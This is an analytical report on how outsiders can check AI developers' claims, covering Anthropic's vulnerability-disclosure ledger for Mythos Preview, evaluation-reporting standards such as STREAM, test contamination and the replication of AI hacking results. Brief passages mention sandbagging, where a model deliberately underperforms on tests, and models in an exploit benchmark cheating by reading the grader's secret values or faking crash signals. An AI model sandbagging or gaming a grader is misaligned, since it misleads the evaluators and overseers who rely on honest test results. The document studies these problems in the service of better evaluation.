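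Outside copies fix this if they include the hashes. On 23 May Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, described the new ledger in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a public mailing list for open-source security. He wrote that it had up to 1,611 entries, which is good evidence of its size on that day. He didn't copy the hashes, so his message can't be used to show that any particular finding was among them. Anthropic makes copying fairly easy by publishing one hash of the dashboard's data with every dated snapshot. Anyone who saved the hash on 2 November can later tell whether somebody has altered that snapshot's data.

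### From 198 reviews to a thousand critical flaws

In April, Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, but contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by hand. The contractors' severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of these reports and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports showed the same agreement, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

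With 198 reviews, chance could shift the 89% by only four or five points. The selection of the reports matters more. Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings first, so the 198 were not a random sample of everything the model had produced.

By May there was a larger test. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme that gives partners access to Mythos Preview, covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and people had since assessed. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the lower rate to the 6,202 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, and forecast that nearly 3,900 would be of that severity. Like the April forecast, this one assumes that the unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones.

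The November dashboard shows exact agreement on severity in 88% of 1,868 cases, close to the April figure. But these cases come only from the ledger, where Anthropic lists findings that it has reported or plans to report. Most of the findings that the firms rejected were probably never listed there.

Agreement was also much worse for the most serious category. Claude rated 302 of the 1,868 findings critical. The firms agreed on 170 of those (56%) and lowered most of the others to high. Seven months after the forecast of over a thousand more critical flaws, outside firms had confirmed 189 findings in the ledger as critical, including some that Claude had rated lower. The published counts don't confirm the forecast, but it may still be right, since it included commercial software, which the ledger leaves out, and most open-source candidates still await review.

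### How many of the candidates are real?

The dashboard counts have grown considerably since May. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* preserves some of the May figures. The number of reviews in May is estimated from the 1,726 confirmed findings and the 90.8% confirmation rate that VulnCheck recorded at the time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
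| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 16.8% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those, or 15.8% of all candidates. Anthropic had reported 13.4% of the candidates to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 12.4% of the reported flaws, or 1.7% of all candidates.

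The 94.2% applies only to the candidates that the outside firms had reviewed, and they had not reviewed 31,590 of the 37,966. Maintainers had received some of those directly, but the dashboard doesn't show how many they judged to be real. The share of all candidates that are real could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99%, if every one is real. It is presumably well inside that range, but the reviewed findings are a poor guide to where, because Anthropic gives priority to those of high and critical severity. A model's less serious findings may well be wrong more often.

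Anthropic also defines "confirmed" generously, counting duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. It says the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

The 3,225 direct reports, 63% of all reports, had no such review. In April Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors were validating every report before it was sent. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unvetted reports, at the maintainers' request according to its progress report. On 8 October, still short of people to validate findings, it launched OSS Scanner, which lets open-source projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly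 5,000 unverified reports. The November number is lower because Anthropic found that many reported findings duplicated others of its own and stopped counting them.

### Why have maintainers patched so few?

In May Anthropic gave three reasons. Most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has since put $35 million in credits into open-source security, partly to pay for patches.

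The deadline still explains a good deal in November, because more than half of the reports in that month's total had entered the ledger within roughly the previous two months. When Garrity examined the ledger in early September, it showed about 2,300 reported flaws, and the dashboard listed 421 as patched, or 18%. Anthropic then added so many new reports that the patched share fell to 12%, even though the number of patches rose by half.

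VulnCheck drew a bleaker conclusion from the same release, calling the figures damning after it counted only 217 fixed entries in the ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard shows 629 patches, and Anthropic's explanation of its terms doesn't account for the gap. Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, which could explain some of the difference. But under that policy, most of the 421 patches it had counted by early September should have appeared in the ledger by the end of October. Either Anthropic is opening entries late or one of the counts is wrong. Until it explains the difference, readers can use the ledger to verify at most about a third of the patches.

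### Which model found them?

In May the dashboard text referred to the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. By November the totals covered findings from Mythos Preview, other models of its class and other Claude models, with discovery dates as early as 1 November 2025. Readers can filter the findings by date and severity but not by model.

The dashboard does not show how many of the 6,009 confirmed findings came from Mythos Preview. The number could be thousands or far fewer, because Anthropic's older models were already good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. The totals support the claim that Anthropic's models, together with its scaffold, budget and staff, find many real flaws. Showing what Mythos Preview added would require a separate count for each model.

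### What the Firefox and curl developers found

A maintainer who fixes a flaw gives some of the best evidence that it was real, since fixing it takes work and mostly benefits the maintainer's own users. According to Anthropic's progress report, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The fixes are strong evidence that the flaws existed, but weaker evidence about how the two models compare, because Mozilla may have searched longer or got better at using such tools between the two versions. The share of reported bugs that turn out to be real wouldn't separate the models either, since Firefox's developers had confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent them from Opus 4.6, according to Carlini and colleagues.

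Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described in May. anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026) relays that only a single low-impact issue remained after the developers removed some false positives. According to Garrity, the model had reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

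One possible reason is that others had already found the other flaws. The curl developers were already receiving a stream of mostly legitimate reports from people using AI tools. But by November, they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of these came before the Mythos Preview scan or may be in newer code, but the number makes it hard to believe that curl had only one flaw left to find in May.

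The second curl result is more detailed. On 5 November OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the developers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the very flaw that it warned about.

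41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the confirmation rates on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 5 (11%) identified what curl's developers call a vulnerability. Either figure could be quoted as the reports' success rate, so it matters which one is meant. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled far too many problems as vulnerabilities, and he noted that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. He didn't know which model Anthropic had used. Anthropic itself had rated nearly all of the findings as low severity, so they are little evidence of how well Anthropic identifies serious flaws.

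### The case against Anthropic's numbers, and the case for them

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), accepted that the programme was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest. A sealed document is useful only once the developer opens it. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that in June ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still secret. Even the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in detail in April was missing from the ledger, although it appears on the November dashboard.

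Ottenheimer (2026), a security consultant, advised company boards in June to put off any decision based on Mythos Preview until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised public report was due. Garrity's September review doesn't mention any such report, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic never published one. Ottenheimer also compared 75 fixes with 23,019 reported vulnerabilities, which makes the record look worse than it was. The 75 fixes were for flaws among the 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported by then, while most of the 23,019 were unreviewed candidates that no maintainer had seen.

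The critics' best point is probably about severity. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. That may well explain the gap, but the maintainers' ratings reflect how people use the software, and the April announcement relied on Claude's ratings.

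VulnCheck also argues that the results are small. It found 442 CVE identifiers attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of these flaws. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence against Anthropic, since coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent exploitation. The CVE count mixes trivial flaws with serious ones and leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed without an identifier.

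Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from people outside the company. Maintainers of 680 projects have received reports, and the flaws with published identifiers include some in Linux, OpenSSL (which encrypts much of the internet's traffic) and the database PostgreSQL. Experts have examined all three for decades. Outside firms rated at least 1,411 findings in the ledger high or critical. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and took this as a sign that Anthropic was too slow. The earlier patches are also good evidence that those flaws were real, because someone else had apparently found them independently. If Anthropic had published everything in April to satisfy its critics, attackers would have had the details of thousands of unpatched flaws.

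Future findings should at least stay secret for less time. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic could also name the model behind each finding and have someone else timestamp each new hash. Neither step would put users at risk, and readers could then begin to check what Mythos Preview found and when Anthropic knew about it.

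## What must an evaluation report contain for others to check it?

The documents behind Anthropic's ledger describe software flaws and reveal little about what any particular model can do. Readers depend on evaluation reports for that information. In these reports, which are often part of a system card, testers explain what they did and found. The reports vary a great deal, and several groups have listed what they should contain.

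One of the most detailed lists of what a report should contain is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). It has 28 criteria in six groups. They started from common faults in published reports and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, industry, academia and civil society. The criteria cover benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend them to hacking.

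Suppose a developer publishes the following (invented) entry about its new model, Heron 2:

> We tested Heron 2 on LabFix, our test of laboratory troubleshooting. It scored 54%, below expert level. We conclude that it gives no meaningful help to people trying to make biological weapons.

All of this may be true, but a reader has no way to tell.

### What the entry leaves out

Nobody can check a claim that a model gives "no meaningful help" without knowing who would be getting the help. A model may be very useful to a beginner even if it is useless to a trained virologist. STREAM's criteria on threat relevance require developers to describe the attackers they have in mind, the route to misuse and the model ability that would help. In one sample answer, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. For full marks, developers must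 also state which scores would count as evidence for or against the ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Otherwise, a developer whose model scored 54% could decide afterwards that anything under 55% was safe.

The developer might add that Heron 2 did worse than a rival's model. Outsiders couldn't check this without knowing how the developer built and graded the test. Nine of the 28 criteria cover these details, including the number of questions, their format, the origin of the marking criteria and any checks on the grading. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. When researchers at the AI company Hugging Face investigated conflicting scores for the same model, they found that people had used different testing software. Developers also change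 published tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended one. That made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the developer documents it.

The criteria on elicitation help readers tell whether Heron 2 failed the other 46% of the questions or refused to answer them. They cover the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the effort testers made to get good answers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends confirming that a low score reflects limited ability rather than refusals or sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a way around them.

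If the developer claimed that 54% was an improvement on last year's 51%, readers would need the information covered by STREAM's performance criteria to check the claim. This includes whether the number is an average or a best result, how many runs it comes from, how uncertain it is and how it changes under other test conditions.

A claim that a model performs "below expert level" also can't be checked if the report doesn't describe the experts, who may have been professors given a day or students given ten minutes. Testers who compare a model with people must report how they recruited the people, how well those people did and how their test differed from the model's. Testers who make no such comparison must explain why and offer some other comparison. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviewed 115 comparisons with people and concluded that existing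 methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

Finally, a developer might write that it released Heron 2 after a careful review. Under STREAM's criteria on interpretation, it should also report how long the reviewers had before release and whether there were notable disagreements. It should connect its conclusion to the test results, describe what would prove that conclusion wrong and predict how models will perform in the near future.

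### The same entry, made checkable

With this information added, the entry might look like this:

> LabFix measures whether a model can give beginners expert advice on failed virology experiments. Before testing, we decided that a score below 50% without safeguards would rule out this ability. Question 17, printed below with an answer, is of average difficulty. Six virologists wrote the 120 short-answer questions and the marking criteria. Another model graded the answers. Two virologists regraded 200 of them and agreed with its grades on 94%. We tested release candidate 3 with and without its safeguards. Both versions could search the web and use 50,000 tokens per question. With safeguards, the model averaged 54% over five runs (95% interval 45% to 63%). It refused 30% of the questions, which we counted as wrong. Without safeguards, it averaged 77% (68% to 83%). Ten other virologists, with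 web access and 15 minutes per question, averaged 62%. We conclude that Heron 2 gives beginners no meaningful help, because answering questions is much easier than laboratory work. A trial in which beginners did better with the model would change our minds. We expect our next model to exceed 85%. Five people reviewed the results for nine days, and one disagreed.

The conclusion is the same as before, but it now looks much weaker, and a reader could reject it without using the model. Heron 2 scored below the experts only because it refused so many questions, and without safeguards it did better than they did. The results also missed the developer's own threshold for ruling out the ability, and the developer then gave a different reason not to worry.

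Even so, the entry would probably get high marks. A STREAM grader gives 1 point for each criterion the developer satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. McCaslin and colleagues stress that these marks measure the quality of the reporting. A report on a badly flawed test can comply fully if it lets outsiders see the flaws, and nobody should use the grade to judge whether a model is safe. A grader working from the report alone also can't detect lies, so a developer that invented its ten virologists would get the same marks as an honest one. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning.

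Under one rule, only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This makes reports longer, but readers can find the evidence in one place.

### Official guidance and Evaluation Cards

Governments have mostly worked on this question through an international network of bodies from nine countries and the EU. The network's first guidance for outside evaluators is AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). According to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, evaluators should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, document their code and check detailed results for errors. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing from the network's American member, the Center for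 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. That draft was out for public comment when the network published its areas of agreement in February 2026, described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

That overlaps heavily with STREAM's criteria on test construction and elicitation. However, the network's guidance leaves out agentic tests (in which a model uses tools over many steps), attacks on safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices still apply to agentic tests but don't address their special problems. The dispute over Mythos Preview was largely about agentic tests and how to interpret them.

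Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, published a broader and less technical guide, *What information should AI evaluators share?* Under this guide, evaluators should at minimum explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest, which is a gap when a developer may be paying the outside firm that tests its model. The Canadian guide, however, has no equivalent of STREAM's thresholds, predictions or record of disagreements.

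ISED cites a report template from CAISI as a sign of where practice is heading, but warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. According to UK AISI, the network's members had agreed that evaluations should be transparent and repeatable, but had not agreed on how much to share or how flexible templates should be.

*Evaluation Cards*, the review of 52 studies introduced earlier, instead describes software that gathers descriptions of tests, records of test runs and details of models, and combines them into one card per model or test. The card flags missing settings, gaps in the documentation and differences between sources, and shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. It also traces each headline number to the exact measurement. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on one part of a test called MATH-500.

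| | Scope | Distinctive feature | What testers may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds, predictions and disagreements | Sensitive details, if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them |
| ISED | Evaluations of language models and systems built on them | Conflicts of interest | Hazardous questions, attack methods and questions that could leak into training data |
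| Evaluation Cards | Public results on all kinds of benchmarks | A trace from each score to the exact measurement | Any field, but the card shows the gap |

All of them say a report should identify the tested model and describe the method and scoring. This agreement would mean more if the groups had worked independently. ISED presents its proposals as consistent with the NIST and network documents, and *Evaluation Cards* includes STREAM among the earlier work it compares itself with.

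Evals-Consensus is a more formal attempt to find out what people agree on. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described the initiative at its start. The initiative used the Delphi method, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. It registered its procedure in advance and invited people from government, industry and academia. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the first guidance came out that month, with a public statement of support from individuals and organisations. This is probably the exercise in which participants agreed on 27 of 32 candidate practices. Practitioners may endorse more in such a vote than they manage to do under a release deadline.

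Biological tests may get further conventions of their own. In August, NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described a working group that will contribute to these conventions. The group's members, whom NTI doesn't name, will compare published methods and discuss their limitations.

### Secret questions and leaked ones

Some test questions would teach an attacker something useful. For these, ISED recommends describing how the testers created and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless made-up examples. STREAM lets developers redact parts of a sample question. In an example about modifying a pathogen, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps but show the structure of the task. They also state that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty, which readers couldn't tell from the redacted text.

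Attack methods are harder to describe safely. If testers found a reliable way around a model's safeguards, publishing a complete account would show others how to use it. ISED suggests giving full details only to developers and trusted public bodies, and a general description to the public.

Contamination affects harmless questions as well. AI companies train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so the questions and answers of a public test may end up in the training data. A later model can then score well because it has already seen them. Testers sometimes add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to filter out the test and others can use to detect that a model has trained on it. This doesn't help much if someone has copied the questions without the string.

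A more reliable method is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. If a model gets 90% of the public questions right but only 60% of equally difficult secret ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. There is still debate about how many to keep secret. ISED argues for a large share, because a developer can use the public questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

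Contamination usually raises scores, so it mainly undermines claims that a model is capable. A low score on a leaked test is, if anything, stronger evidence of weakness, provided the model performed as well as it could. Contamination can also lead a developer to mistake memorised answers for a dangerous ability and restrict a model unnecessarily.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a widely used public coding test, partly because of likely contamination but also because many of its tasks were flawed. Outsiders can't find such flaws in questions they never see. Secret tests can also stop being useful. The February digest describes a study of 60 benchmarks, about half of which were saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models. Keeping test sets private offered no robust protection against saturation.

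Testers could use hash commitments, as Anthropic did for software flaws. They would publish the hash of a secret test when reporting a score. If the questions are harmless, they would release them once they stop using the test. Readers could then confirm that the testers hadn't replaced any questions, and look for faulty ones.

### How do published reports fare?

The available evidence suggests that outsiders often can't check AI developers' public claims. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. Chaudhury used his own six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could check each claim using only the information released with it. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and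 lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the 21% is a rough figure. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be between about 12% and 34%. A single author designed the rubric, and a more lenient rubric might have passed many more claims. But the true share would have to be more than double 21% for most claims to be checkable.

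*Evaluation Cards* covers a much larger sample of roughly 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where both developers and outsiders had reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and developers none. Results came from only one party for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

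These figures partly reflect how the software collects its data. It relies on a community archive and automatic extraction, so a setting may be blank even though the original report included it. Most of the results also don't concern dangerous capabilities.

Outside testing does not necessarily solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only vaguely and give little detail about their methods, and that by some analyses reporting has got worse. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100, the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. But the index covers much more than evaluations, including training data and computing power, and the 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so the fall overstates how much any one developer's reporting got worse.

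Even a difficult test can be reported well. AISI's account of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones would do fairly well on many of STREAM's questions, even though STREAM wasn't written for hacking evaluations. AISI described the task, the attempts, the token limit and the lack of defenders, and gave results for other models. The human comparison is the weakest part, because an estimated completion time doesn't show how many professionals would finish the task.

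### Is a longer report worth having?

A developer could fill in every field and still mislead readers by choosing an easy test and describing it at such length that the one important sentence is hard to find. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer built its test. They also had five people grade two reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarified its wording.

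This makes empty answers harder to write, but a determined developer could probably still write them. Specific answers at least give critics claims to check. In the Heron 2 entry, the developer had to admit that it missed its own threshold, which it could easily have left out of a general discussion of risk.

The burden on honest developers is a more serious concern, because they often write these reports under intense commercial pressure. McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and they hope their template will save time. But *Evaluation Cards* notes that people have historically not taken up documentation that evaluators must complete by hand. Its software avoids most of that work, but it can't extract information that nobody published.

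Outsiders can do a lot of checking without rerunning the test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not make replication possible, because the model, the scaffold or the questions may be private. But a report can still give readers enough information to question its claims. For example, readers could question Anthropic's forecast of more than a thousand critical flaws because the company had published how often its contractors agreed with the model's ratings and which reports the contractors had reviewed.

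A report also helps outsiders if they get better access later, as they did when Anthropic released a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. To try to repeat an earlier result on such a model, they need to know which checkpoint, scaffold and budget the original testers used.

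## What counts as replicating a capability claim?

Two security companies tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could find the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that the model missed the flaw in all eight attempts. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that it found the flaw in all three. If the two tests had been equally hard, the three successes in eleven attempts would all have fallen in Vidoc's test only once in 165 times, so luck is a poor explanation. The model and the flaw were the same, so the companies must have run or scored the test differently.

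The debate about Mythos Preview also mixed up four claims. Recognition means spotting a flaw in a short piece of code. Discovery means finding one in a large program without being told where to look. Exploitation means turning a known flaw into a working attack, and uniqueness means that no other available system can do the same. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was very good at discovery and exploitation, and in arguing for withholding the model, it assumed that no public model came close. Several of the best-known "replications" tested whether other models could do what Anthropic had described. They never ran Mythos Preview, so they couldn't confirm or refute what it had done.

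### What has to match

Because a replication differs from the original test on purpose, readers can interpret the result only if they know everything that changed. Eight conditions matter most:

- The checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. Some comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, so people were arguing about two models with one name.
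- The scaffold, including the instructions. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, describes a test of whether models can tell which commands are safe to run against a website. The small model Haiku 4.5 was right 90.1% of the time and Mythos Preview only 77.8%, but the testers had tuned the instructions to Haiku.
- The tools. On a set of web applications whose flaws were all visible in the source code, Ziegler's team found that models lost more from having no access to the running website than from having no access to the code.
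- The hints. A model that knows which function to examine has a much easier job than one that starts with the whole program.
- The budget. In tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of the six longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without that limit it solved the task every time.
- The number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts succeeds at least once in three about 49% of the time, so nobody should compare one model's best-of-three score with another's average.
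- The safeguards. When Semgrep gave the model DeepSeek R1 the whole file containing Mythos Preview's best-known FreeBSD flaw, three of its eight answers were empty or refusals. Those three don't show what it could have found.
- The scoring. *ExploitGym* is a test in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Mythos Preview broke into 226 of its targets, but only 157 of those count if the model must have used the intended flaw.

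Contamination can also distort a replication, because a model's training data may include write-ups of a known flaw and sometimes finished attacks. In a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), Cheng and colleagues used only attacks reported after every tested model's training data ended, which left them with 12 cases.

Testing models under exactly the same conditions can still be unfair. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In one version of the test, every model got the same reminders during a run, for example to submit what it had so far. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle stage of an attack on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, with about three times as many connection failures that ended its runs early. Someone who had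 seen only the results with reminders would have badly underrated Gemini. To compare models, it is probably best to report results from both a common set-up and each model's own, as Lee and Brumley did for GPT-5.5.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If an AI system breaks into a test machine once, and nobody cheated, it can do so under those conditions. Later failures show that it succeeds less often than expected, but they don't disprove the capability. A failure has many more possible explanations. The system may have lacked the ability, refused the task or been unlucky, or the testers may have given it too few tokens, poor instructions or the wrong tools.

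In Lee and Brumley's common set-up, GPT-5.5 made three attempts at each of 41 flaws and never reached the final stage of an attack, which is running code of its own choosing. In Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, it reached that stage once. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the 123 failures in the common set-up that GPT-5.5 couldn't do this. Codex may not be the reason it succeeded, since GPT-5.5 had already completed every stage but the last on the same flaw in the common set-up, but the success still shows that the model can do it.

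However, the model has to succeed without cheating. Lee and Brumley found and closed two ways to cheat in early versions of their test. A model could read the grader's secret values from the disk or fake the signal that a program gives when it crashes. The grader now picks new random values for every round and gives credit only if the attack works in all three rounds. It is an ordinary program, so no other model has to judge whether the attack worked.

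Human help is harder to measure. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a sceptical blog post, relays an email from Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic explaining how Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw. Carlini wrote the scaffold for finding flaws, adapted it to FreeBSD and started the experiment. After the model found the flaw, he moved it to a second scaffold for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic called the result fully autonomous. That may fairly describe what happened inside each scaffold, but an expert built both and decided when to move from one to the other.

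A claim that only Mythos Preview can do something, such as find a particular flaw, is easier to refute than to support. One verified success by a public model under comparable conditions is enough to refute it, while failures by a handful of other models support it only weakly.

### Three successes in ten, then six

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. These results raise the question of how much ten attempts can show. Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic's partners had received in April, so AISI's widely quoted first result came from a weaker model than the one already in use.

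A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p is the observed share of successes and n the number of attempts, the interval runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width:

- centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, so the centre is the success rate after adding about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the real ones. This pulls estimates from small samples towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0 and 100%. The method assumes that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same.

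With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. With 6 in 10 it runs from about 31% to 83%. (The exact interval for the first result, given earlier as 7% to 65%, is wider because that method is deliberately cautious.)

Any success rate between 31% and 60% fits both results. The newer checkpoint may therefore be no better at this attack, but the overlap doesn't show that the two are equally good. Two intervals can overlap somewhat even when there is clear evidence of a difference, so testing the difference directly is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, nine successes would be split at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time by chance. A 95% interval for the improvement runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 60, which is too wide to help much in deciding how worried to be.

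On Cooling Tower, AISI's other network, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI reports 0 of 10 for all other models. If those models include the earlier checkpoint, chance alone would produce a combined difference this large across the two networks, in either direction, about 7% of the time. AISI's judgement that the newer checkpoint was stronger is probably right, but most people who repeated the "three to six" comparison left out the Cooling Tower result, which is stronger evidence.

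Comparisons with GPT-5.5 have the same weakness. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later post gave 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The difference matters little, since 2 in 10 is compatible with any rate from 6% to 51%. These runs were too few to show whether the early Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 or equal to it, but they showed that a second company's model could complete the attack within a month of the announcement. According to Axios, Anthropic had expected other companies to need another six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

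To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a true rate of 30% and one of 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, each checkpoint would take up to 4 billion tokens. Getting more information from each attempt uses fewer tokens. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which counts an attempt that stopped at step 31 differently from one that stopped at step 5. But steps within an attempt depend on each other, so ten attempts at 32 steps provide far less information than 320 separate observations.

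### Could small models do the same?

In the most quoted test of other models, Fort and his team at AISLE gave eight models the functions that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with some context, such as which data came from the network. The OpenBSD prompt also told the models to consider the comparison that goes wrong. Each model got one request and no tools.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time, a tiny number by 2026 standards. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b recovered it fully, a second model recovered part of it, and another called the code robust. Fort's team also asked how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and thought several of the answers were promising, but didn't test them.

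This is a test of recognition, and Fort wrote that it didn't show small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. He argued that a good system would narrow the search first, and a cheap model could then do much of the analysis. That is plausible, but narrowing the search may take most of the effort. Another security vendor, Xint, called the step AISLE had tested narrow and relatively easy in *You Don't Need Mythos*, since Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files.

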